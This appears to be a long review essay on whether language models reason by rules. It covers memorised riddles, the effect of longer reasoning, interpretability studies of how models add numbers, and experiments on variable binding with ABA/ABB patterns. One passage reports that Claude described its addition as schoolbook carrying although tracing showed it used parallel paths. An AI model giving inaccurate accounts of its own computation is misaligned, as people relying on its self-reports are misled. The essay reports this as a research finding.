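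Models may have remembered the answers to the real riddles. To check, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

Memorizing a riddle helped models solve the original but made them less likely to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in how well a model reproduced a riddle multiplied its odds of solving the original by 1.43 and its odds of solving the altered version by 0.76. A 50% chance of solving a riddle would therefore become about 59% for the original and 43% for the altered version. This is good evidence that models partly relied on memory. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still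 solved 86% of the altered ones, so a model can memorize a riddle and still solve an altered version of it.

The comparison with people has two weaknesses. Fascendini and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for every model and asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation, while people could take as long as they liked. They also excluded the few cases in which a person already knew the riddle but kept the riddles that models remembered. People who know a riddle by heart might also miss a small change and give the usual answer.

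Famous probability problems can cause the same error. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a version of the three doors problem in which the player should not switch doors. Several models still recommended switching, which is the right answer to the original problem.

### Does longer reasoning remove these errors?

Researchers first looked for intuitive errors in language models with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions that each suggest a wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents.

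Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* that GPT-3, a model from 2020, also often answered 10 cents. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported that such errors had emerged in language models but disappeared in ChatGPT. A correct answer to the original question is now weak evidence of reasoning, because many books and websites give the solution. An altered version would be a better test. For example, if the bat costs $1, rather than $1 more than the ball, 10 cents is correct, and a model that repeats a memorised "5 cents" will be wrong.

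The most direct way to measure the effect of longer reasoning would be to test the same model with it on and off, using pairs of original and altered questions. Li and colleagues left each model on its default setting, and Fascendini and colleagues turned extended reasoning off throughout, so neither study made this comparison. Other studies make less exact comparisons, and in most of these, models do better with longer reasoning.

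*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of them, and GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, solved 29.5%. o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed, GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 missed, and both missed 57. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 58.4%, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 48.3%. These models differ in more than how long they reason, so the gaps may have other causes.

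Wunderlich's results allow a somewhat closer comparison between related models. On the car wash question, the reasoning variant of Grok 4.1 was right eight times in ten and the non-reasoning variant never was. Kimi K2 Thinking was right twice, while Kimi K2 Instruct was always wrong. But Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro was always wrong, while Sonar Pro was right four times, for its odd reason about food. These tests used only the trick version, so they can't show whether reasoning made the models more selective or just more inclined to say "drive".

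Long reasoning doesn't always help. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) made small changes to school-level problems. The scores of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high often fell by more than 60%, and thinking for longer did not seem to help, though a model might have taken some of the changes for typing errors. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks describes a case in which DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer to the car wash question in its written reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and recommended walking. A longer chain of thought therefore gives a model more chances both to notice a constraint and to abandon a right answer.

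Halimeh and colleagues ran the same six models with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. On a simple task of counting letters, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3%, mostly because the models did better on made-up words, whose letter counts they couldn't have memorised. The models then chose between two products in each of six categories in a simulated online grocery store. In one condition, the store had already selected one of the products. In another, it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. Without either influence, models would pick the selected or labelled product about half the time.

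| | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Chose the product with the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Reasoning made the models slightly less likely to accept the store's selection and slightly more likely to follow other customers (98%, up from 96%). Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes what influences a model without making the model more resistant overall. But choosing the product that customers like best isn't clearly a mistake, especially for a shopper with no other preference, so the increase could reflect better use of relevant information.

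## How language models add numbers

There is no agreed procedure for solving a riddle, but addition has an exact rule that everyone learns at school. To add 36 and 59, you start with the last digits: 6 + 9 = 15, so you write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, and the answer is 95. In general, let a and b be the two digits in a column and c the carry from the column to its right (0 if there is none). Then

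digit to write = (a + b + c) mod 10

where "mod 10" means the remainder after dividing by 10. The next carry is 1 if a + b + c is at least 10, and 0 otherwise. The same rule works in every column, so anyone who can add single digits can add numbers of any length.

A model could also get short sums right by memorising the answers rather than using a rule, since there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. Researchers have therefore looked at what happens inside a model when it answers a sum without writing any steps.

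### An estimate and a last digit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other determines the last digit, which must be 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

Neither path carries a 1. Carrying is unnecessary if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so only one of them can be that close to the estimate. If the true sum is 95, an estimate of 92 leads to the right answer, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85, because 85 is closer to 89 than 95 is.

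The researchers tested this by suppressing parts of the computation. When they suppressed the activity that represents a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which is still about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the activity for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, which does not have the last digit of 6 + 6. The two paths therefore seem largely separate, but this description is incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that the tools may introduce artefacts.

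The activity for "6 plus 9" also appears outside arithmetic problems. In one list of references, the model had to predict the year a journal published volume 36. The year was 1959 plus the volume number, and the model correctly predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the activity for "6 plus 9" with the activity for "9 plus 9", it predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the model isn't just recalling the answer to a familiar sum.

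### What the model says it did

When asked how it got 95, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers had traced how it produced 95 in that same conversation and found that it used the parallel paths, so its explanation was wrong. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of adding in a single pass.

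The explanation is still a correct argument that 36 + 59 = 95, but it doesn't describe how the model computed the sum. If the model had written these steps before its answer, as in a chain of thought, it could have used the 15 and the carried 1.

A model can also explain a procedure correctly and get the answer wrong. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both answered that 9.11 was greater than 9.9, although they could describe exactly how to compare decimals. Zhang concludes that the design of these networks prevents them from carrying out exact symbolic operations, and that supposed arithmetic circuits may be only coordinated pattern matching. The examples show that describing a procedure and carrying it out are separate abilities, but they don't show that the design rules out exact operations, because a network can be exact over a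 limited range, for instance by storing every answer.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined individual neurons in four models, mainly Llama 3 8B. A neuron here is one unit of the small network in each layer. When active, it adds a fixed vector to the current token's vector, which can raise the scores of certain answers.

Many of the important neurons responded to simple numerical patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, to particular digits or to two equal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection a "bag of heuristics".

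For example, four such neurons could together add 36 and 59. One could raise the scores of results from 80 to 100, another those of results from 90 to 110, a third those of odd numbers and a fourth those of multiples of 5. Only 95 fits all four, so it would get the highest score, although no single neuron would have worked out the sum.

About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to at least one pattern, but many of the matches could be loose because they counted any overlap above 60% as a match.

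They then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. On sums that fit the pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It fell less on other sums. One would expect a partial drop if several heuristics support each answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a given problem was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

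More neurons matched the problems the model got wrong than the problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of heuristics. On the problems it got wrong, the matching neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less on average.

### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, but reached a different conclusion. They found that the models represent a number by its position on several circles and along a line. On a circle with period T, counting up by T takes you once around, so the number n is at an angle of 360° × n / T. To add two numbers, you add their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. The table shows how this works for 36 + 59.

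| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less any full turns | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The largest circle would be enough on its own if the model could read it precisely, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart. The interpretability company Goodfire suggests in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that the smaller circles help to tell them apart. This would resemble how Claude seems to combine a rough size with an exact last digit.

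To test whether the models use the circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and then replaced its internal representation of that number. Inserting the real activations for the right number raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Inserting only the right number's position on the circles and the line raised it by up to 7.21, about 86% as much. They also modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations of the same circles, which preserved roughly 75% of the performance those neurons gave.

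This is strong evidence that the circles matter for addition. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles, so it is still a hypothesis that the models rotate anything. They also say that a model could use this method together with others. The circles for the sum explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, although Llama was the most accurate. It got 98.0% of two-digit sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J.

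### The same neurons in both accounts

The two accounts are compatible in that both can describe the same neuron. A neuron that responds when a sum is a multiple of 5 implements a heuristic, and it also marks a position on the circle with period 5. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons of this general kind in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They fall into groups, each of which computes the sum for a circle with a different period.

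The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The circles it uses have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 12. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activity from the month question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a month question, the model tended to answer February.

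Even when the model named the wrong month, this kind of copying revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. Many of its mistakes therefore came from converting the sum to a month, not from adding.

The circles don't explain everything, however. The researchers could control the answer through the circles only by making them about ten times larger than normal. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to bring its circles closer to the ideal shape, without training it on the correct answers. Its accuracy on month questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about as much as with ordinary training. But copying the improved circles into the original model raised its accuracy only to 37.3%, so the training must have improved something else as well.

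### Digits, words and code

A model with a general way of adding should use it whether a problem is written as "36 + 59 =", a story about apples or a line of Python. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this on three Llama 3 models in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026). They listed the most important neurons for each format and kept those that appeared on all three lists.

For addition and subtraction, the model kept nearly all of its performance when the researchers preserved about 100 to 500 shared neurons in each of the later layers and replaced the activity of the other neurons there with averages. Removing the shared neurons quickly made the model worse, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. These tests left the earlier layers and attention steps intact, so they don't show that the whole computation is the same in every format.

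The researchers also looked at problems that a model solved in words or code but not in digits. They copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures for addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% for multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use the same circuit, which is sometimes in the wrong state. This is plausible, but the repair is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of these neurons directly raise the score of the right answer, and copying their activity may simply supply that answer. The neurons' roles also varied somewhat, with only 54% of the shared addition neurons matching exactly the same kinds of pattern in all three formats, although the patterns for most of the others overlapped.

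A model's accuracy can depend on the format of a problem even when the formats share neurons. On multiplications with answers below 1,000, Llama 3 8B got 97% right in Python, 75% in digits and 65% in word problems. The calculations were the same, so the model must have been worse at using its arithmetic in some formats than in others.

### When heuristics amount to a rule

A set of heuristics that correctly added every pair of two-digit numbers could amount to a rule. The exact last digit of a sum and an estimate off by less than 5 are provably enough to determine the sum. A system that always produced both would be following a valid procedure for addition, though not the one people learn at school. It would also meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement that operations respond to form, since any two numbers could fill the two places in the addition.

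The estimate would have to be proportionally more precise for longer numbers. For two six-digit numbers, it would still have to be within 5, but the sum could be almost two million. Carrying, by contrast, needs only the sums of single digits, however long the numbers are.

A model can avoid the problem by splitting long numbers into shorter pieces, but then it has to carry between the pieces. Llama 3 reads up to three digits as one token, and nearly all the experiments above used numbers that fit in a single token, so those experiments can't show how a model handles 999,999 + 1, where a carry from the last digit changes every other digit. The model also has to write the first digits of the answer first, although carrying starts from the last digit.

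A gradual fall in accuracy on longer numbers doesn't show which method a model uses, because occasional slips would cause the same fall in a system that carries. The kind of error is more informative, but some errors are ambiguous. An answer of 85 for 36 + 59 could come from a failure to carry or from an estimate that is too low. Sums with nothing to carry, such as 32 + 51, are a better test, because an answer of 73 or 93 would suggest a bad estimate.

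Feucht and colleagues found clearer evidence for circles in an error. When they copied activity from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. Both numbers are at the same position on every circle with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The error came from an intervention, so it doesn't show how often models make such mistakes on their own.

The month questions give some direct evidence about larger sums. In the experiments by Todd and colleagues, the original model was always right when the sum was at most 12, but much less accurate above that. Training on sums up to 24 fixed almost all the errors in that range and helped with sums up to 36, with smaller gains above 36. Someone who had learned a general rule for counting months should not have needed new examples for each range, though part of the difficulty was converting the sum to a month.

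These studies examined the internal arithmetic of models from 2021 to 2024, and newer models may add differently. Nikankin and colleagues also caution that results might differ for models that read one digit at a time, because the schoolbook method depends on separating a number into its digits. A model doesn't need to do the whole sum in one pass if it writes out each column or uses a calculator.

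## Variables inside networks: the ABA and ABB patterns

Numbers have features that help a network add them, such as size and last digit. Most rules of inference don't rely on such features. Modus ponens, for example, applies to statements about anything, so a system that uses it has to keep track of which statement fills which place. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether a neural network can do this without a built-in mechanism. In recent experiments, researchers have looked for such a mechanism using some of the simplest patterns that need a variable.

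### The dispute over structure

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* is that thought is systematic. They pointed out that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised lines from a phrase book could know one sentence and not the other, but people who know the language understand both, presumably because they build both thoughts from the same parts.

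Inference is systematic in the same way. Anyone who can conclude that John went to the store from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store" can also conclude it from "John and Mary went to the store". A network that gives each statement its own node could support the first inference but not the second. An engineer could add both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a theory to explain why minds always have both, and they knew of only one mechanism that would guarantee this, a system of structured symbols. McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, puts their challenge as a dilemma: networks are an inadequate theory of the mind if they can't explain systematic thought, and they are not an alternative to a language of thought if they explain it by implementing one.

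In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) defended the networks by dividing the mind's work between two processors. The conscious rule interpreter follows instructions that people can put into words, such as the textbook rules a beginner in physics applies. The intuitive processor handles perception, fluent speech and nearly all skilled performance, and takes over from the rule interpreter as people become experts.

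Smolensky took the intuitive processor to be a network in which each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. He rejected the idea that it too follows rules, only unconsciously. He thought a description in terms of concepts and rules could be useful but would be incomplete, informal or imprecise, and that only a description of the units could be exact. He acknowledged that it would be a defeat if networks turned out merely to implement symbolic programs.

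### Four properties that deduction needs

A newer argument leaves open whether representations are symbols or patterns of activity. Wu (2026), in *The Reasoning Error About Reasoning*, proposes four properties that a system's representations must have to support deduction:

| Property | What it allows | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Operability | Picking out one part of a representation and changing it | The system can't replace "dogs" with "cats" in "all dogs are mammals" |
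| Consistency | Keeping the meaning of a term fixed during an inference | "Mammal" means something slightly different in each premise |
| Structural preservation | Carrying relations from the premises to the conclusion | The chain from A to B to C breaks on the way |
| Compositionality | Treating the arrangement of parts as part of the meaning | "All A are B" and "all B are A" come out the same |

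Binding a variable plausibly combines operability, to access an item, with compositionality, to give it a role. Wu argues that generalising from examples, drawing analogies and reasoning about causes need only some of the four properties, or rough versions of them, because their conclusions are not certain. Deduction needs all four in full, because an argument is either valid or not.

Wu concludes that giving a statistical learner more parameters, data or computing power can't produce reliable deduction unless the structure of its representations also changes. Wu argues that a system that is right 95% of the time at each step only simulates deduction, because its errors compound over a long argument. But errors also compound for someone who knows the rule and occasionally slips, so we can't tell from lower accuracy on long arguments whether a system's representations have the four properties.

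The claim about scaling is also weaker than it sounds, because Wu counts any process that gives a system the four properties as a change of structure, including ordinary training. The claim would still hold if a larger model trained on more data acquired them. Whether a given model has the properties is therefore an empirical question. Wu infers that current models lack them because their accuracy depends on content, declines with length and is lower on plausible fallacies. However, some models from 2025 judge syllogisms almost perfectly, and a model can show belief bias while applying a rule. Looking inside a network is a more direct way to find out whether it has the properties.

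### A pattern that word associations can't complete

Consider how the last of these three lines should continue:

> cup lamp cup / sand fork sand / tiger bread ...

The answer is "tiger", because the third word in each line repeats the first. The pattern is ABA, where A and B are variables that any word can fill. If the first two lines were "cup lamp lamp" and "sand fork fork", the pattern would be ABB and the answer would be "bread". In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues used these patterns to argue that seven-month-old infants can learn rules.

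Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such problems to Llama3-70B, a model from 2024. Each of the 2,000 prompts had two complete examples and an incomplete third, all made of randomly chosen English tokens. The model answered 95% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from repeating one of the last two words at random.

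The associations a model has learned for "tiger" and "bread" don't indicate which of the two should come next, and a strong one, such as "butter" after "bread", would lead to a wrong answer. Simple copying doesn't work either. Many language models have induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. But "tiger" and "bread" don't occur earlier in the prompt, and the lines share only their pattern of repetition.

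### Three stages in Llama3-70B

Yang and colleagues found that the model solves these problems in three stages, each with its own group of attention heads. In each head, a comparison between positions determines where information comes from, and a separate set of numbers determines what information the head moves.

Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, act at the last word of each complete example. At the second "cup", a head attends to the first "cup" because the words match. Yang and colleagues propose that the head then copies the matching word's position within its line, rather than its identity. The second "cup" therefore receives a label meaning roughly "same as the first item", which is the variable A. The second "sand" receives nearly the same label, although it is a different word. In an ABB prompt, the head attends to the middle item instead, and the label stands for B.

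Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, act at the end of the prompt, where the model produces the next word. They attend to the last word of each complete example. Both examples end in A, so the heads predict that the unfinished one will also end in A. These heads are mostly distinct from ordinary induction heads. Across all the model's heads, the scores for the two roles had a correlation of only 0.13.

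Retrieval heads in later layers turn the variable back into a word. They attend to the item that fills A in the unfinished line, "tiger", and copy it towards the output. Programmers call a similar operation dereferencing, in which a program uses a stored address to fetch whatever is there. The same variable thus stands for "cup" in the first line, "sand" in the second and "tiger" in the third, as variable binding requires.

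### Separating the variable from the word

To test this account, Yang and colleagues copied activity from one prompt into another. They chose pairs of prompts for which the copied activity would have different effects depending on whether it represented a variable or a word. The table shows a version with a single complete example. In both rows, the receiving prompt is "cup lamp cup / tiger bread", whose correct answer is "tiger".

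| Prompt that supplies the activity | Its own correct answer | Expected answer if the activity carries a variable | Expected answer if it carries a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp cup cup / bread tiger | tiger | bread | tiger |
| cup lamp cup / bread tiger | bread | tiger | bread |

In the first row, "cup" is the third word of both prompts, but it is A in one and B in the other, so copying a representation of the word "cup" should change nothing. Copying a representation of B should make the model treat the pattern as ABB and prefer "bread". The correct answer to both prompts is "tiger", so the copied activity can't produce this change by supplying an answer, as it might have in the experiments with arithmetic. In the second row, the pattern is the same in both prompts and only the order of the last two words differs, so only activity that carries a word should change the answer.

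Yang and colleagues measured how far each swap moved the model's preference from one word to the other. Activity behaved like a variable in early layers at the last word of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. In later layers, activity at the end of the prompt behaved like a word. These results are averages over only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. On another 20 prompts, switching off the most important heads of any of the three types quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Switching off the least important heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost all the heads in the model were off.

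The variables are not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of the first two groups of heads across prompts and found that they were similar mainly when the variable was the same, but also retained some information about the word. This might help explain content effects. Knowledge about particular words similarly interferes with the syllogism circuit in GPT-2 Medium.

It is also hard to tell exactly what the variable is. In this task, A is always the first item and always goes with the ABA pattern, so the swaps can't distinguish "the next item is A" from "the rule is ABA" or "copy the first item". In fact, the symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, which represent the task that a prompt's examples illustrate (the correlation is 0.82). All three mechanisms would work for arbitrary words, but "copy the first item" is a much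 more limited skill than using variables in general.

### What makes the mechanism appear

Llama3-70B learned from an enormous, varied collection of text, so studying the finished model can't show which features of the training led to the mechanism. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) therefore trained their own networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. Their standard network used the design of GPT-2 Small, a transformer with 12 layers and roughly 90 million weights. Each prompt had one complete example and the first two tokens of another. The tokens were arbitrary labels such as "tok13" and "tok49".

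Li and Webb looked for a representation of the pattern by trying to reverse it. They recorded the activity at the third token in 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens, and averaged it for each pattern. The tokens balance out, so the difference between the averages reflects only the pattern. Then they took a new ABA prompt and changed the activity at its third token, in every layer at once:

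new activity = old activity − average for ABA + average for ABB

They did the reverse for ABB prompts. A prompt flips if the network then gives exactly the answer that would be correct under the other pattern. The flip rate is the percentage of prompts that flip. A high rate means the network represents the pattern the same way whatever the tokens are, and that its answers depend on this representation.

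The flip rate was much higher when the training data were more varied:

| What varied in training | Less varied | Flip rate | More varied | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens | close to 100% |
| Number of rules (100 tokens) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens that only ever fill one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

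The result for 200 examples is unsurprising, because those networks had learned their training examples but failed on new ones. Networks that succeed on new prompts but have a low flip rate are more interesting. With two rules and a vocabulary of 100 tokens, for example, such networks had a flip rate of only 5%.

A small vocabulary probably makes it easier for a network to succeed without a general rule. With 50 tokens, there are about 11 million possible prompts, and the 2 million in the training set cover 18% of them. With 10,000 tokens, there are about 20 quadrillion, and a training set of the same size covers one in ten billion. The effect of adding rules is harder to interpret because pattern length might also have contributed. The ten rules were patterns of five tokens, such as ABABA and ABCBA, whereas the two rules were patterns of three.

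### Tokens that always play the same role

The last row of the table reports a direct test of whether networks learn an association or a rule. Li and Webb restricted some tokens so that half of them appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. They call the share of tokens restricted this way the role-token bias. At 100% bias, a network doesn't need to detect that a token repeats. It could learn, for instance, that if the third token belongs to the A group, the answer is the first token of the unfinished example. Networks trained this way scored near the maximum on new prompts that kept tokens in the same roles, but their flip rate was near zero.

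Li and Webb then swapped the roles, so that tokens from the A group appeared only as B and vice versa. This wouldn't affect someone who had learned the pattern. With a vocabulary of 100, networks trained without bias passed this test, but networks trained at full bias failed. With a vocabulary of 10,000, networks passed at every level of bias.

The failures are the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn expected from networks. A network that can complete a pattern when "tok13" is A, but not when it is B, resembles a person who understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". The successes at full bias are less conclusive. A network that always chose whichever of the last two tokens belonged to the same group as the third token would be right on both the ordinary and the reversed prompts without checking whether a token had been repeated.

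### A late change of method

The flip rates for small vocabularies were measured when the networks first reached 95% accuracy. When Li and Webb kept training them on the same data, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. With 50 tokens, the rise took about 6.5 times as much training as reaching high accuracy. The networks apparently first learned a statistical method that worked on new prompts, and much later replaced it with one that used the pattern. Accuracy was high before and after the change, so ordinary test scores would not have revealed it.

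A much smaller transformer, with two layers and about half a million weights, skipped the statistical phase. It took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that the small network didn't have enough capacity for the statistical method. If so, extra capacity can delay learning a rule by making a shortcut available.

### Networks without attention

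Li and Webb tested whether noticing repetition depends on attention, which compares tokens with one another, by altering the transformer in three ways. The first version gave each position its own weights in part of every layer, the second used the same numbers for choosing a source and for the information moved, and the third replaced the usual comparison with a small learned network. The first two had flip rates of 100%, and the third averaged about 90%.

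Li and Webb also trained a plain multilayer perceptron, a network that has no attention and receives all the tokens of the prompt as one long list of numbers. With a vocabulary of 10,000, its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its maximum accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Bias and vocabulary affected the two networks in much the same way. Li and Webb conclude that varied data, not the design of the network, is the main cause of the symbolic mechanism.

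That conclusion is reasonable for this task, but the test of the perceptron was less specific because a perceptron has no separate activity for the third token. Li and Webb had to change its whole internal state instead. The result shows that the network represented the pattern independently of the tokens, but not that it attached a variable to a particular token. How the perceptron computes its answers is still unknown.

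Another task comes closer to the usual meaning of binding. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network has to answer "tall". The experiment used arbitrary tokens instead of names and adjectives, and the pairs changed from prompt to prompt. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt had proposed that language models solve such problems by giving a person and their attribute the same internal label, or binding ID. Li and Webb swapped the labels and counted how often the network named the other person's attribute. This flip rate was 100% for both the transformer and a perceptron, but only 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens. With a large vocabulary, it fell to 44% when each token was always a name or always an attribute.

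### How the small networks differ from Llama

The transformers that Li and Webb trained on ABA and ABB patterns developed only part of the mechanism in Llama3-70B. Three heads in an early layer behaved like symbol abstraction heads, attending from the third token to the earlier token that matched it. But Li and Webb found no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads.

The networks seem to apply the pattern by rotating a vector. The vector at the end of the prompt holds both tokens of the unfinished example, in separate parts reserved for A and B. Later layers rotate it differently for each pattern, so that the right token ends up in the part that determines the output. To check this, Li and Webb trained simple classifiers on activity from one pattern and tested them on the other. In the first five layers, the classifiers identified the token in the role of A, and from the eighth layer on,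 they identified the correct answer.

So networks can solve the same problem with different mechanisms, and the findings about varied data apply most directly to the first stage in Llama. Li and Webb suspect that the other two stages need more rules, or more uncertainty about which rule applies, but haven't tested this.

### What this means for the dispute

These results count against the idea that only a built-in symbol system can make a network systematic. Nobody built variables into the perceptron, but training gave it at least a representation of the pattern that worked across thousands of tokens. The results also suggest an answer to those who ask why systematic abilities appear. If the data are varied enough, shortcuts tied to particular tokens stop working or become harder to learn than the rule.

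Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that these networks succeeded by implementing symbols, a possibility they had always allowed. Yang and colleagues accept much of this, and say their results vindicate the claim that human-like reasoning needs some kind of symbol processing, innate or learned. But the design of these networks does not guarantee systematic reasoning. The same design can become systematic or full of gaps depending on its training data, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the architecture of the mind ruled such gaps out.

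For Smolensky, the important question is how exact the symbolic description is. The variables in Llama3-70B retain traces of particular words, so a description in terms of A and B is only approximately right, as he predicted. Some evidence from a different task also suggests that language models do more than implement familiar symbolic theories. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) studied how people and models learn the meaning of made-up adjectives from examples. "Wudsy", for instance, might mean "blue or small, but not both". Language models matched people's behaviour at least as well as a leading kind of symbolic model with built-in logical operators. But the language models made qualitatively different predictions from the symbolic model about which rules people learn, so Loo and colleagues think they are unlikely to be implementing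 it.

Increasing only the number of training examples raised the flip rate from near zero to 100%, and further training raised it at least part of the way in networks with small vocabularies. These findings are evidence against a strong claim that readers might draw from Wu's argument, that more data or computing power would never change a network's structure. They don't refute the argument itself, because a network that acquires variables through training counts as having changed its structure.

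All this evidence comes from very simple tasks. The ABA and ABB patterns involve only one relation, sameness, and the answer is always one of two tokens that the model has just seen. The patterns have no premises that could be true or false, so they don't test validity. The new prompts in the experiments by Li and Webb used tokens from the training vocabulary, so it's unclear whether the networks could bind a variable to a token they had never encountered. Each prompt needs only one application of the rule, while a derivation may need hundreds, with the variables taking new values at every step.

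## Following a known procedure: shift ciphers and the Tower of Hanoi

A model that can bind a variable once could carry out a long procedure by doing so repeatedly with new values. Chain of thought lets it do this because later passes can read the result of each step. Each pass then needs to make only a small inference, which may be as simple as recalling that C comes before D. So even if association supplies every step, the written sequence can amount to applying a rule.

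Hinton drew a similar distinction in 1990 between inferences a network makes by settling once and those that require it to settle several times. A transformer's forward pass isn't quite the same as settling, because it ends after a fixed number of layers whether or not the network has reached a stable state. But answering in one pass resembles settling once, and writing out a derivation resembles settling repeatedly, with the text carrying each result forward.

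In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2026) compared the two ways of reasoning in small transformers. In one task, they gave a network five implications, such as K→F, C→D, B→C, A→B and D→E, and it had to decide whether A→E follows. A two-layer network learned the task when its training examples included the chain of implications (here A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E) before the verdict. It can't have memorised the answers, since there are about 469 billion possible problems. Networks trained to give only the verdict failed to learn the task unless the training problems contained statistical shortcuts.

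But writing out steps doesn't always divide up the work. In another task, the network had to write the path from the root of a branching tree to a given leaf. To choose the right branch at the first fork, it first had to trace the path back from the leaf. A six-layer network learned to do this inside its layers. So a single pass can contain several steps of inference, but the number of layers limits how many.

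William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal published the main theoretical results on this limit in 2023 and 2024, and *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. Without intermediate tokens, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems, though they may need to be wider for longer inputs. If the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the input's length, transformers can also solve problems in NC1, a class that allows circuit depth to grow slowly with input length. NC1 contains TC0, and computer scientists generally believe it is larger.

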